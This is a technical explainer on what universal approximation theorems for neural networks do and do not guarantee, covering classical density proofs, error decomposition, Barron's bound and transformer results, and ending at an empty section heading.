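# What universal approximation theorems do and do not guarantee about learned functions

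## Networks, target functions and four kinds of error

A universal approximation theorem is a result about which functions artificial neural networks can compute. A neural network is a formula that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the entries of a medical record, into an output. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing them changes the function. Mathematicians proved the classical theorems around 1990. In the best-known version, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any tolerance, however small, some large enough network stays within that tolerance of the function at every input in the set.

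The universal approximation theorem establishes only that a suitable network exists. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, supposes that students have already met the theorem "invoked in somewhat mystical ways". In practice, engineers obtain a working network by fitting its parameters to examples, so the network they get depends on the examples, the fitting procedure, and how well the examples express what the engineers wanted.

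### The network formula

A network with one hidden layer computes

g(x) = c₁ s(a₁·x + b₁) + c₂ s(a₂·x + b₂) + … + cₙ s(aₙ·x + bₙ),

or, for short, the sum of cₖ s(aₖ·x + bₖ) for k from 1 to n. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied sums of this shape.

The input x is a list of d real numbers. Each of the n terms contains one hidden unit. Unit k multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results (the dot product aₖ·x, where aₖ is the list of d weights). It then adds a constant bₖ, the bias, and applies the activation function s. The network's output is the sum of the units' outputs, each multiplied by its own output weight cₖ. The activation function takes one variable, is the same for every unit, and does not change during training. Two common choices are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and ReLU, max(0,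 t), which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones. A network with n units and d inputs has n(d + 2) parameters, so one with 100 units and a 28-by-28-pixel image as input has 78,600.

If s leaves its input unchanged, the network can only compute straight lines and flat planes, however many layers it has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows this with a short calculation. Each layer is then a weighted sum plus a constant, and feeding one such sum into another produces a third of the same kind.

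The number n is the width of the layer. Depth is the number of layers, counting the output layer but not the input, so the formula above has depth two. A deeper network passes the outputs of each hidden layer to the next, and its width is the number of units in its widest hidden layer. Papers count depth differently, which is why many simply call a network with one hidden layer "shallow".

With s and n fixed, each choice of real weights and biases gives a function, and these functions form the set that networks of width n can compute. The sets are nested, because setting a wider network's extra output weights to zero lets it compute any function a narrower one can. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) takes the union of these sets over all n. Each function in the union needs only finitely many units, but there is no upper limit on that number across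 the union. The paper's density results concern the union, whereas an engineer works with one n.

### Two ways to measure closeness

"Within a given tolerance" needs a measure of distance between functions. The uniform error between g and f on a stated set of inputs is the largest value of |g(x) − f(x)| on the set, or the least upper bound if there is no largest value. The mean-square error under a distribution μ is the average of (g(x) − f(x))², with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, describe μ as the relative frequency of input patterns. According to Hornik, the choice of measure depends on the application. Uniform error is appropriate where the network must do well on all inputs at once, and mean-square error where only average performance matters.

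The two can disagree badly. Take inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and compare the zero function with a narrow triangular spike that rises to height 1 at x = ½ and is zero outside the stretch from ½ − w to ½ + w. Three ReLU units produce this spike exactly:

(1/w) [ s(x − ½ + w) − 2 s(x − ½) + s(x − ½ − w) ].

The uniform error is 1 for every w, while the mean-square error is 2w/3, or about 0.0007 when w = 0.001. A taller, thinner spike widens the gap. With height 10 and w equal to one millionth, the uniform error is 10 and the mean-square error is below 0.0001. A test on a thousand random inputs would almost certainly miss that spike.

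If two functions differ by at most ε everywhere, the mean-square error between them is at most ε² under any distribution. A uniform guarantee therefore implies a mean-square guarantee, but the converse is false.

Mean-square error also depends on the distribution of inputs, so a value computed for one distribution may not hold for another. If users later supply only inputs spread evenly over the stretch under the height-1 spike, the mean-square error between the same two functions becomes one third.

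### Labels, loss and gradient descent

Supervised learning starts from a training sample, a list of inputs xᵢ each paired with a label yᵢ, the answer recorded for that input. A loss function scores a prediction g(x) against the label y. The squared loss, (g(x) − y)², is a standard choice for numerical outputs. The training loss is the average loss over the sample, which a computer can calculate. The expected loss is the average over all the pairs that the same source could produce, weighted by their probability. People care about the expected loss, but they cannot calculate it exactly because they don't know the distribution behind the data.

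Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the training loss. It starts from some initial setting of the parameters, typically random. At each step the computer works out how fast the training loss would rise if each parameter θ increased slightly, and then moves every parameter a little the other way:

new θ = old θ − η × (slope of the training loss in θ),

where η is a small step size. Most large-scale training uses a stochastic version, which estimates the slopes from one example or a few at a time. Either way, the procedure uses only local slopes. As Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, points out, the existence of an excellent approximator somewhere among the possible parameter settings does not settle whether gradient descent will get there.

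### The intended function, the training target and the learned function

People often talk about "the function" a network learns as if there were one candidate. There are at least three.

The intended function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the designers want. The training target is the function with the lowest expected loss among all functions, whether or not any network computes it. The loss and the process that generates inputs and labels together determine this target. For squared loss, it is the average label at each input. The learned function is the function the network computes when training stops.

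Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate if sent home untreated. Its records show what happened to past patients, but doctors admitted and treated the ones who looked ill. In one group, doctors treated every patient and 5% deteriorated, whereas 30% would have deteriorated without treatment. For this group, the intended function is 0.30 and the training target is 0.05. A network trained on a few thousand records might output 0.08. More records would move its output towards 0.05 and further from 0.30.

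Researchers have given this gap several names. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) calls it "target specification bias", a mismatch between the recorded variable and the one decision makers have in mind, and argues that it persists independently of any limitation in the data. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which deals with predictive models that support human decisions, calls it "target variable bias". A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew a similar three-way distinction for AI systems in general. According to Analytics India Magazine, the team separates an ideal specification (what the designers want), a design specification (the blueprint used to build the system) and a revealed specification (how the system behaves). This distinction addresses the same worry but matches the three functions only loosely, since a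 blueprint is not itself a function from inputs to outputs.

### The four-term inequality

Two more functions complete the route from what training produces to what the designers wanted. One is the best fit to the sample, meaning the function in the network class with the lowest training loss. The other is the function in the class that lies nearest to the training target. Write f for the intended function, t for the training target, p for the nearest function in the class, q for the best fit to the sample and ĝ for the learned function. Let ‖g − h‖ stand for the distance between two functions, here the square root of their mean-square error. Distances obey the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), so

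‖ĝ − f‖ ≤ ‖ĝ − q‖ + ‖q − p‖ + ‖p − t‖ + ‖t − f‖.

The distance from the learned function to the intended function is at most the sum of the optimisation error, estimation error, approximation error and target error. The same inequality holds if every distance is measured by uniform error.

A simple numerical example illustrates the terms. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the intended function is f(x) = x. The labels come from an instrument that reads 0.1 too high, with random noise that averages out to zero, so under squared loss the training target is t(x) = x + 0.1. The network class is deliberately very limited and contains only constants. The constant nearest to t is 0.60. Suppose the labels in the sample average 0.63, which makes 0.63 the best fit to the sample. Gradient descent on the squared loss, starting at 0 with step size 0.1, closes a fifth of the remaining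 gap at each step. If training stops after 15 steps, it has reached about 0.61.

| Error | The two functions it separates | In the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation error | learned function and best fit to the sample | 0.61 and 0.63: distance 0.02 |
| Estimation error | best fit to the sample and nearest function in the class | 0.63 and 0.60: distance 0.03 |
| Approximation error | nearest function in the class and training target | 0.60 and x + 0.1: distance 0.29 |
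| Target error | training target and intended function | x + 0.1 and x: distance 0.10 |

The four terms add up to 0.44, but the learned function is 0.31 from the intended one. The inequality gives only an upper bound, because errors can offset each other. Here, stopping training early happened to cancel some of the error due to the sample.

The first three terms have a long history in learning theory, usually as differences in expected loss rather than distances. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write the excess expected loss of the learned function over the training target as an exact sum of approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. For squared loss the two measures are closely related, because the excess expected loss of any function equals its mean-square error from the training target. Unlike a distance, however, a difference in expected loss can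 be negative, and the early stop in the toy case gives an optimisation error of about −0.0008 in expected loss. Estimation error is called "generalization error" in *Deep Network Approximation in Terms of Intrinsic Parameters* (2021) and "statistical error" in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a recent survey by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026).

Bottou and Bousquet assume, for simplicity, that the best fit to the sample exists and is unique, which is doubtful for neural networks. A network with more parameters than examples can often fit the sample perfectly in many different ways, and q could be any of them. The inequality holds for every choice of q, but the division between optimisation error and estimation error depends on which one is chosen. Jiao and colleagues avoid the choice by bounding the statistical part with twice the largest gap between training loss and expected loss anywhere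 in the class. However, a single badly behaved function can inflate this bound even if training would never go near it. The nearest function p can also fail to exist, when networks get ever closer to the target without any of them being closest. In that case, p can be replaced by a function whose distance from the target is within a tiny margin of the infimum.

None of these three-term accounts includes the target error. They measure all error relative to the training target, which is reasonable for a theory of learning from data, but they do not address whether that target was the right one.

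Universal approximation theorems concern only the approximation error, ‖p − t‖, and show that adding hidden units can drive it to zero. In the toy case, replacing the constants with wide enough networks would make the 0.29 as small as one likes. The 0.10 would not change, since neither f nor t depends on the network. The other two terms would change with the new class, and quite possibly grow. Bottou and Bousquet note that a larger family of functions has a smaller approximation error and a higher estimation error. Sutherland asks whether fitting the sample within a large enough class must generalise to new data, and whether gradient descent comes close to the best fit, and answers "Maybe not" to both.

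In 1989, Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. Inadequate learning covers both estimation and optimisation error, while having too few units causes approximation error. The third cause is noise in the labels, which raises the expected loss of every function, including the training target. Their list omits the case where the labels consistently follow the wrong rule.

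## The density theorems of Cybenko, Hornik and Leshno

Adding hidden units can make the approximation error as small as one likes because the functions that networks compute are dense in a larger space. A set of functions is dense in a space if, for every function in the space and every positive tolerance, the set has a member within that tolerance of the function. In the classical theorems, the dense set consists of the functions that networks of any finite width can compute, and the larger space is usually C(K), the continuous functions on a compact (here, closed and bounded) set K of inputs.

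### Cybenko's theorem

Cybenko worked on the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ, where each of the d inputs lies between 0 and 1. His activation functions are sigmoidal, meaning that s(t) tends to 1 as t goes to plus infinity and to 0 as t goes to minus infinity. They have to be continuous, but they need not rise steadily. His theorem is:

for every continuous function f on [0, 1]ᵈ and every ε > 0, there exist a width n and weights and biases aₖ, bₖ, cₖ such that the network g satisfies |g(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in [0, 1]ᵈ.

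The function and the tolerance are fixed first, and the width n may depend on both. For the usual activation functions, no single width works for every function, as step units show. A step unit outputs 0 below some threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards. With one input, a network of n step units is constant on each of at most n + 1 stretches of the interval. Let f zigzag between −1 and 1, reaching the two extremes alternately, n + 2 times in all. Two neighbouring extremes must fall in the same stretch, where the network has only one value, so its uniform error is at least 1, no better than that of the zero function. A wider network can approximate this f closely, but the same argument gives a faster zigzag that the wider network cannot approximate.

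Pinkus (1999) notes in the survey *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* that, for networks with several inputs, there is generally a limit to how closely a fixed number of units can approximate any reasonable class of functions, whatever the activation function.

### The proof by contradiction

Let S be the set of functions that networks of any width can compute, and let R be its closure, which is S together with every function that members of S can approximate arbitrarily closely. The theorem is equivalent to R = C([0, 1]ᵈ). Cybenko assumes that R is not all of C([0, 1]ᵈ) and derives a contradiction in four steps.

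1. A linear functional is a rule that assigns a number to each function and respects sums and multiples (the average over the cube is one example). Since R is a closed subspace and not the whole space, the Hahn–Banach theorem supplies a continuous linear functional L that is zero on every function in R but is not zero everywhere.
2. By the Riesz representation theorem, L is an integral. There is a finite signed measure μ, a spread of positive and negative mass over the cube, such that L(h) = ∫ h(x) dμ(x) for every continuous h.
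3. A single hidden unit is itself a network, so L is zero on it. Hence ∫ s(a·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for every choice of a and b.
4. Cybenko calls s "discriminatory" if the only measure satisfying all these equations is the zero measure. For such an s, μ is zero, so L is zero everywhere, which contradicts step 1.

The first step of the argument requires unlimited width. The sum of two networks of width n is generally a network of width 2n, so the functions computed by networks of a fixed width do not form a subspace.

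The last step is to show that sigmoidal functions are discriminatory, which is Cybenko's Lemma 1. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by an ever larger factor makes the sigmoid steeper, and in the limit it is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. The equations in step 3 then imply that μ gives zero mass to every half-space (everything on one side of a plane) and to every plane. Subtracting one half-space from another gives a slab, and adding thin slabs of different heights approximates the waves sin(a·x) and cos(a·x). The integral of every such wave against μ is therefore zero. This means that the Fourier transform of μ is zero, which is true only of the zero measure.

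In 1992 Cybenko published a correction to this last part of the proof, which left the theorem unchanged. He thanked Raymond T. Melton for finding an error in the proof of Lemma 1 and for supplying a proof that the Fourier transform vanishes because every half-space has measure zero.

The four steps show that no continuous function can lie outside the closure. They don't involve a particular target function f, so they give neither the width nor the parameters of a network that approximates it. Cybenko wrote that he had "focused only on existence", and he suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Constructive proofs also exist. Cybenko lists some by others, and he had earlier given one himself for networks with two hidden layers.

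### A construction with one input

With a single input, anyone who can evaluate the target function can write down the weights. Sutherland gives the argument for a function f on [0, 1] that satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ M|x − y|, which means roughly that its slope never exceeds M in size.

Choose a tolerance ε and use N step units, where N is M/ε rounded up. Place their thresholds at 0, ε/M, 2ε/M and so on, and call these points b₀, b₁, b₂, …. Give the first unit the output weight f(0), and give each later unit the output weight f(bᵢ) − f(bᵢ₋₁). As x moves to the right, it switches the units on one at a time. Once unit i is on, the sum of the active weights is

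f(0) + [f(b₁) − f(0)] + … + [f(bᵢ) − f(bᵢ₋₁)] = f(bᵢ),

because everything else cancels. The network therefore holds the value f(bᵢ) until x reaches the next threshold. Over that stretch x moves at most ε/M, so f changes by at most M × ε/M = ε.

For M = 10 and ε = 0.01, this takes 1,000 units spaced 0.001 apart. Halving ε doubles the number of units. Sutherland adds that a function with flat regions needs fewer units, because a new step is needed only once f has changed by more than ε.

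The input weights here are all 1, and every output weight after the first is at most 0.01 in size. If sigmoids replace the steps, a sigmoid that rises from under 1% to over 99% within an interval 0.001 wide needs an input weight of about 10,000.

The construction also computes its weights from exact values of f at 1,000 chosen points. A training sample rarely supplies those values, so a learning procedure has to estimate them.

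A similar idea works for several inputs, with small boxes in place of short intervals, although the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Which activation functions work

Hornik and colleagues reached the same conclusion as Cybenko in 1989 with a different proof. Their squashing functions never decrease and run from 0 to 1, but they may have jumps. The proof first allows a network to multiply the outputs of hidden units together. With products allowed, the networks' functions form an algebra, and the Stone–Weierstrass theorem applies. The theorem states that an algebra of continuous functions on a compact set is dense if, for any two points, some function in it takes different values at them and, for every point, some function in it is nonzero there.

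Ordinary networks do not multiply hidden units, so the products have to go. The identity

cos u · cos v = ½ cos(u + v) + ½ cos(u − v)

replaces a product of cosine units with a sum of them, and sums of squashing units can in turn approximate the cosines. Pinkus calls the method "somewhat circuitous".

The same paper extends the result from continuous functions to measurable ones, a class so broad that the paper describes functions outside it as pathological. The guarantee for measurable functions is weaker. For any probability distribution over inputs and any ε > 0, some network differs from the target by more than ε only on a set of inputs with probability below ε. On those inputs, the network can be wrong by any amount.

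In 1991 Hornik dropped the requirement that the activation function look like a sigmoid. Following Cybenko's four steps, he proved that every bounded, nonconstant function is discriminatory. Such a function gives density in mean-square error under any finite measure on the inputs and, if it is also continuous, in uniform error on compact sets. (The printed statement of his Theorem 1 has "unbounded" where the abstract and the proof require "bounded".) ReLU is unbounded, but the difference s(t) − s(t − 1) of two ReLU units is a bounded, nonconstant ramp, and Hornik points out that one such combination suffices.

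In his abstract, Hornik describes his second result as showing that continuous mappings "can be learned uniformly over compact input sets". The theorem shows only that networks can approximate these mappings, and neither its statement nor its proof involves data or a training procedure. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) were more careful, writing in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that their paper "does not concern learning".

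Leshno and colleagues determined which activation functions allow universal approximation. Suppose the activation function s is bounded on every bounded interval and the closure of its set of discontinuities has zero length. Then networks with one hidden layer are dense in the continuous functions, uniformly on compact sets, if and only if s is not a polynomial.

The proof that s must not be a polynomial is short. If s is a polynomial of degree m, each hidden unit computes a polynomial of degree at most m in the inputs, and so does any sum of units. However many units the network has, it therefore cannot approximate most continuous functions arbitrarily well.

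For the other direction, Leshno and colleagues first reduce the problem to one input, using the fact that sums of functions of the form h(a·x) are already dense. Then suppose that s is smooth. The expression

[ s((w + h)x + θ) − s(wx + θ) ] / h

is a network with two units. As h shrinks to zero, it approaches x s′(wx + θ), which at w = 0 is x times the constant s′(θ). Repeating the step k times gives xᵏ times the k-th derivative of s at θ. Since s is not a polynomial, for each k there is some θ where that derivative is not zero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x, hence every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's classical theorem every continuous function. For an s that is not smooth, the proof first blurs it by averaging shifted copies, which is again a sum of hidden units.

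A small case shows what this costs in weights. With the sigmoid, θ = 1 and h = 0.01, the three-unit network

[ s(1 + hx) − 2 s(1) + s(1 − hx) ] / (h² s″(1))

stays within about 0.00001 of x² for all x between −1 and 1. Two of its output weights are about 110,000 in size and the third is twice that. Reducing h to 0.001 divides the error by a hundred and multiplies the output weights by a hundred. No network of three sigmoid units equals x² exactly, so this class has no nearest function to x², only closer and closer ones with larger and larger weights.

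The bias also matters, as Leshno and colleagues show with the example of s(t) = sin t. Without biases, every unit sin(wx) is an odd function, meaning that it changes sign when x does, and no sum of odd functions comes close to cos x on the interval from −1 to 1. Adding a bias of π/2 removes the problem by turning a sine unit into a cosine unit.

The input weights and biases can be restricted without losing density. In the smooth case, the proof differentiates only near w = 0, and Pinkus shows that the input weights can come from any set containing a sequence that tends to zero. The biases can come from any open interval on which s is smooth and not a polynomial. Pinkus warns against using such a small set of weights in practice.

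### Where the conditions matter

A theorem about a compact set does not constrain the network outside that set. For example, on the whole real line, a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units cannot approximate sin x uniformly. The network levels off towards a constant as x grows, while the sine keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, so the uniform error is at least 1, again no better than the zero function's. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units eventually becomes a straight line, so its error is also at least 1. Hornik's result for mean-square error does cover normally distributed inputs, which are unbounded, because inputs far from the centre are so rare.

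Continuous networks cannot approximate, uniformly and to arbitrary accuracy, a target that has a jump. If f jumps from 0 to 1, a continuous g has nearly the same value immediately on either side of the jump, so its uniform error is at least ½. Hornik gives an example where the error is still at least ½ even though f is continuous at every input. The inputs are all numbers between −1 and 1 except 0, and f is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. This input set is bounded but not closed, because 0 is missing.

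Every classifier with sharp boundaries has jumps, so this case is common. Cybenko proves that for any finite division of the cube into measurable regions, some network comes within ε of the correct region number everywhere except on a set of volume at most ε. This result doesn't control where the errors fall, and a set of small volume can contain a large share of the inputs that users supply if most of them lie close to a boundary. For a single closed region, Cybenko also proves that some network correctly classifies every point inside the region and every point at least ε away from it, so any errors lie outside the region and within ε of it.

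Large weights are necessary only when width is limited. A thousand copies of a unit with output weight 1 act like one unit with output weight 1,000, so unlimited width makes up for a cap on the weights. Capping both limits how closely a network can approximate some functions. The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so a network with one input, 100 sigmoid units and no weight above 10 in absolute value has a slope of at most 100 × 10 × 10 × ¼ = 2,500. If f rises from 0 to 1 over an interval 0.0001 wide, the network can rise by at most 0.25 over that interval, so its error is at least 0.375 at one end or the other.

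The theorems also assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In the common 32-bit number format, each sigmoid value in the network for x² carries a rounding error of up to about 0.00000003. Output weights of 110,000 and 220,000 can turn these errors into an error of about 0.01 in the result, roughly a thousand times the error in exact arithmetic. With h = 0.001, the rounding errors can reach about 1, as large as the function itself. Past a certain point, shrinking h makes the computed result less accurate, even though the error in exact arithmetic keeps falling.

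### Floating-point networks

In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a universal approximation theorem for floating-point numbers, the finite set of rounded values that computers use. They explain that simply rounding the parameters in earlier proofs does not work, because the real-number proofs they extend need weights or intermediate results too large for the format, and rounding errors invalidate many of the steps.

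Unlike the classical theorems, theirs allows any target function, continuous or not, once its values have been rounded to the format. The network matches this rounded target exactly at every floating-point input in [−1, 1]ᵈ. An exact match is plausible because there are only finitely many such inputs, so any function on them is a finite table. The result holds even for the identity activation function, s(t) = t. In exact arithmetic, a network with this activation can compute only affine functions, but floating-point addition and multiplication round their results, and rounding is nonlinear.

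The theorem also covers ranges of inputs. Interval analysis takes a range of possible inputs, carries it through the network layer by layer, and returns a range certain to contain the output. For the networks in the theorem, that range runs exactly from the target's smallest value on those inputs to its largest. So for any ideal classifier whose answers do not change under small disturbances of the input, there is a floating-point network that gives the same answers, and interval analysis can prove that the network is stable.

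In the same paper, Hwang and colleagues report that ordinary networks reached over 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images to classify, while the best provably robust networks stayed below 63%. If a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for these images, the theorem implies that some network matches it, so a lack of expressive power cannot explain the gap.

### Deep networks and transformers

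Narrow networks can also be universal if the number of layers is unlimited. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) recounts Hanin and Sellke's proof that hidden layers of width d + 1 are enough for a ReLU network with d inputs and one output. Sutherland notes that deep, narrow networks can be universal even with polynomial activation functions.

This does not conflict with Leshno's theorem, which concerns a single hidden layer. Take s(t) = t². One layer of such units can only produce polynomials of degree two. But

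xy = ½ [ (x + y)² − x² − y² ],

so three of these units multiply two numbers, and several layers can multiply as many numbers as needed. A deep network can therefore compute any polynomial, and polynomials are dense.

*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a general rule for deep models. A class of feedforward networks is universal for every number of inputs if and only if it contains at least one operation that is not affine, that is, not just a weighted sum plus a constant. The rule applies only to classes that allow components to run side by side and are "definable", a notion from mathematical logic that excludes functions with infinitely many oscillations. It covers attention and layer normalisation, two standard components of language models. The paper concludes that approximation power is "a baseline rather than a differentiator",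 and that architectures should be compared on properties such as inductive bias, stability and ease of training. That seems right, since a property that nearly every design has cannot explain why one works better than another.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have their own universal approximation theorems. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text, each represented as a list of numbers. Its attention layers update each token with a weighted average of information from the tokens in the sequence. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) survey the results in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*. The first, by Yun and colleagues, covers continuous functions on a compact set that map sequences of a fixed length to sequences. The proof resembles the staircase construction. It divides the set of inputs into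 small cubes and approximates the target by a constant on each. Attention layers give each token a tag that depends on the whole sequence, and the layers that process each token separately then convert the tags into outputs.

A transformer without information about position can only approximate functions for which shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Positional encodings, extra numbers that mark each token's place, remove this restriction. Later proofs needed much simpler architectures. According to Abbasi and Hooshmand, a single attention layer with one head (one set of attention weights), followed by a feedforward network, is enough. *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (2025) reports that later work extended Yun's approach to some sparse forms of attention, in which each token attends to only a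 few others.

However, some continuous functions cannot be approximated by transformers that use a popular design called relative positional encoding, which represents the distance between two tokens but not the position of either. Abbasi and Hooshmand attribute this result to Luo and colleagues, and it applies when the encodings enter only through the attention weights. For example, such a model cannot number the tokens in a sequence of identical tokens. Attention weights add up to 1, and any weighted average of identical tokens is the same token, so the model must give the same output at every position. Luo and colleagues also proposed a modification that restores universality. Abbasi and Hooshmand describe universality guarantees for transformers as "often existential and silent on optimization", much as Cybenko described his own.

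### Other dense families

Karl Weierstrass showed in 1885, long before anyone proved density for neural networks, that polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on a closed interval. Sutherland remarks that people rarely say decision trees "can do anything!!", although this is as true of them as it is of neural networks.

Pinkus argues that density does not imply an efficient scheme for approximation, but that a model without density cannot be of much use because it cannot approximate a large class of functions. His example is a network with no hidden layer and an increasing activation function. If two opposite corners of a square are labeled 1 and the other two are labeled 0, the network's output differs from the label by at least ½ at some corner, whatever its weights.

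At the other extreme, density can hold for families that no one would want to train. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give a striking example, simplified from earlier work. The family consists of the functions

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊t⌋ is the largest whole number not above t. It has three adjustable numbers, and it is dense in the continuous functions on [0, 1] in uniform error.

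The formula stores the target's values in its parameters. The parameter θ₃ cuts the interval into pieces numbered from 0, and the inner cosine turns each whole number into a different irregular value (apart from cos 0 = 1). The formula then multiplies these values by a very large θ₂ and takes the cosine again, which scatters the results between −1 and 1. As θ₂ varies, the results come arbitrarily close to any list of values in that range, including the list that matches the target on each piece. The parameter θ₁ sets the overall scale.

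The drawback is that θ₂ can be very long. Suppose there are 1,000 pieces and each value must be right to within 0.01. A randomly chosen θ₂ produces one mid-range value to this accuracy about once in 160 tries, so it produces all 1,000 about once in 160¹⁰⁰⁰ tries. On this rough count, a suitable θ₂ has about 2,200 digits before the decimal point. The staircase network for M = 10 and ε = 0.01 spreads comparable information over 1,000 output weights.

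The activation function can also contain the information needed for the approximation. Leshno and colleagues remark that, with one input, a suitable continuous activation function lets a single hidden unit approximate every continuous function. One way to build it is to list all polynomials with rational coefficients, which are dense in the continuous functions, place each on its own interval of the real line, and connect the pieces continuously. Approximating a function then only requires choosing the unit's bias to select a polynomial close enough to it.

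Mao and Xu conclude that the number of parameters alone is not a meaningful measure of how efficiently a family approximates. They propose counting the bits needed to store the parameters, and find that by this measure no method fundamentally exceeds the approximation order of classical methods.

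## How many units an approximation needs: Barron's bound

Cybenko's 1989 paper left open how many hidden units an approximation of a given quality needs and which properties of the target function determine that number. He guessed that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers" of units because of the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of approximation methods to need exponentially more resources as the number of inputs d grows.

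### The curse of dimensionality

The exponential growth comes from the number of grid cells. If we divide the range of each input into ten parts and store one value of the function for each cell, one input requires 10 values, two require 100, and 20 require 10²⁰.

Smoother functions need fewer parameters. Suppose that f has r derivatives whose squares have a bounded average. Polynomials and other classical methods with N parameters then reach an error of order

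N^(−r/d),

where the error is the square root of the mean-square error. Mao and Xu start from this rate, which these methods cannot improve on for the worst function in the class. With r = 2 and one input, halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many parameters. With r = 2 and 20 inputs, it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many. Twenty derivatives would bring the 20-input problem back to the rate for one derivative and one input, but few people would assume that much smoothness about an unknown function.

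If all we know about f is a limit on its slope, no method can avoid exponential growth with dimension. We can divide the 20-dimensional unit cube into 10²⁰ cells of width 0.1 and place in each cell a pyramid of height 0.05 that points either up or down. Every choice of directions gives a continuous function with slope at most 1. There are 2 to the power 10²⁰ such functions, and any two of them differ by 0.1 at the tip of some pyramid. A single approximation can therefore be within a uniform error of less than 0.05 for only one of them, so a method that handles them all needs at least 10²⁰ bits to distinguish them. A network whose parameters take up a trillion bits can match only a vanishing fraction of these functions. Cybenko's guess was therefore right for this class, and a theorem can guarantee that a modest number of units is enough only for a smaller class.

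### The Barron constant and the 1993 theorem

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found such a class by treating functions as sums of waves. The Fourier representation of f is

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω.

The vector ω contains one frequency for each input. Its length |ω| measures how fast the wave oscillates, and |f̂(ω)| is the wave's amplitude. The Barron constant is

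C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

the total amplitude of the waves with each one weighted by its frequency. For example, the single wave cos(10x₁) has C_f = 10, however many other inputs there are. Doubling a function doubles its constant, and so does squeezing it to half its width. If C_f is finite, the slope of f never exceeds C_f, but a limit on the slope does not make C_f finite.

Only the values of f on the chosen set of inputs matter, so we can extend f outside that set in whatever way gives the smallest constant. This lets the theorem cover linear functions, which are not sums of such waves over the whole space.

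The theorem covers every f with finite C_f, every sigmoidal activation function (continuous or not) and every distribution of inputs on the ball of radius R around the origin. For each n, some network with n hidden units and an added constant satisfies

mean-square error ≤ (2RC_f)²/n.

With R = 1 and C_f = 10, the bound is 400/n, so 40,000 units guarantee a mean-square error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula and affects only the number of parameters. A network with 40,000 units has 880,001 parameters with 20 inputs and about 40 million with 1,000. In a note added in proof, Barron halves the factor 2RC_f for sigmoids with values between 0 and 1, so 10,000 units are enough for the same guarantee.

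The theorem also limits the output weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 2RC_f, or 20 in the example. The basic theorem allows arbitrarily large input weights, but for the standard sigmoid, letting them grow like √n ln n (to about 2,100 for 40,000 units) is enough to keep the error of order 1/n, with a larger constant.

A bound on the mean-square error still allows narrow spikes of large error. But Mao and Xu cite later results that also give a dimension-independent rate for the uniform error, for ReLU units and a closely related class of functions.

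### The proof by random sampling

The proof expresses f as an average over infinitely many hidden units and then estimates that average from a random sample of those units.

The difference f(x) − f(0) is a sum of terms of the form cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ, each multiplied by its amplitude |f̂(ω)|. On the ball, each term is at most R|ω| in size before this multiplication. If ω is chosen at random with probability proportional to |ω||f̂(ω)|, and each wave is rescaled to compensate, then f(x) − f(0) is the average of these random waves. Dividing by C_f makes the probabilities add up to one, and none of the rescaled waves is larger than RC_f.

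Each wave varies in only one direction, so a staircase of step units, like the one in the previous section, can approximate it as closely as desired, whatever the number of inputs. Between the centre of the ball and its edge, the step heights add up to at most RC_f on each side, for a total of at most 2RC_f. The staircase is therefore an average of single step units, each with an output weight of at most 2RC_f. Steep sigmoids can replace the steps, so an average of ordinary hidden units with bounded output weights can approximate f(x) − f(0) to any desired accuracy.

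If we draw n of these units independently and take the mean of their outputs, the expected value of this mean at any input x is f(x) − f(0). Its variance is 1/n times the variance of a single unit's output, so it is at most (2RC_f)²/n. Averaging over the inputs gives the same bound for the expected mean-square error. At least one draw must have an error no larger than this expected value, and its n units form the network in the theorem. In the example, a single unit's output is at most 20 in size, so its variance is at most 400, and with 40,000 units the bound on the mean-square error is 0.01.

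The number of inputs does not affect the last step, because the variance of a mean falls as 1/n however many numbers describe each draw. Barron credits this sampling argument to Maurey.

Like Cybenko's proof, this one does not supply the network. Sampling the units at random would require the Fourier transform of f, which is unavailable when f is the unknown function behind a set of data.

### Fixed and adjustable units

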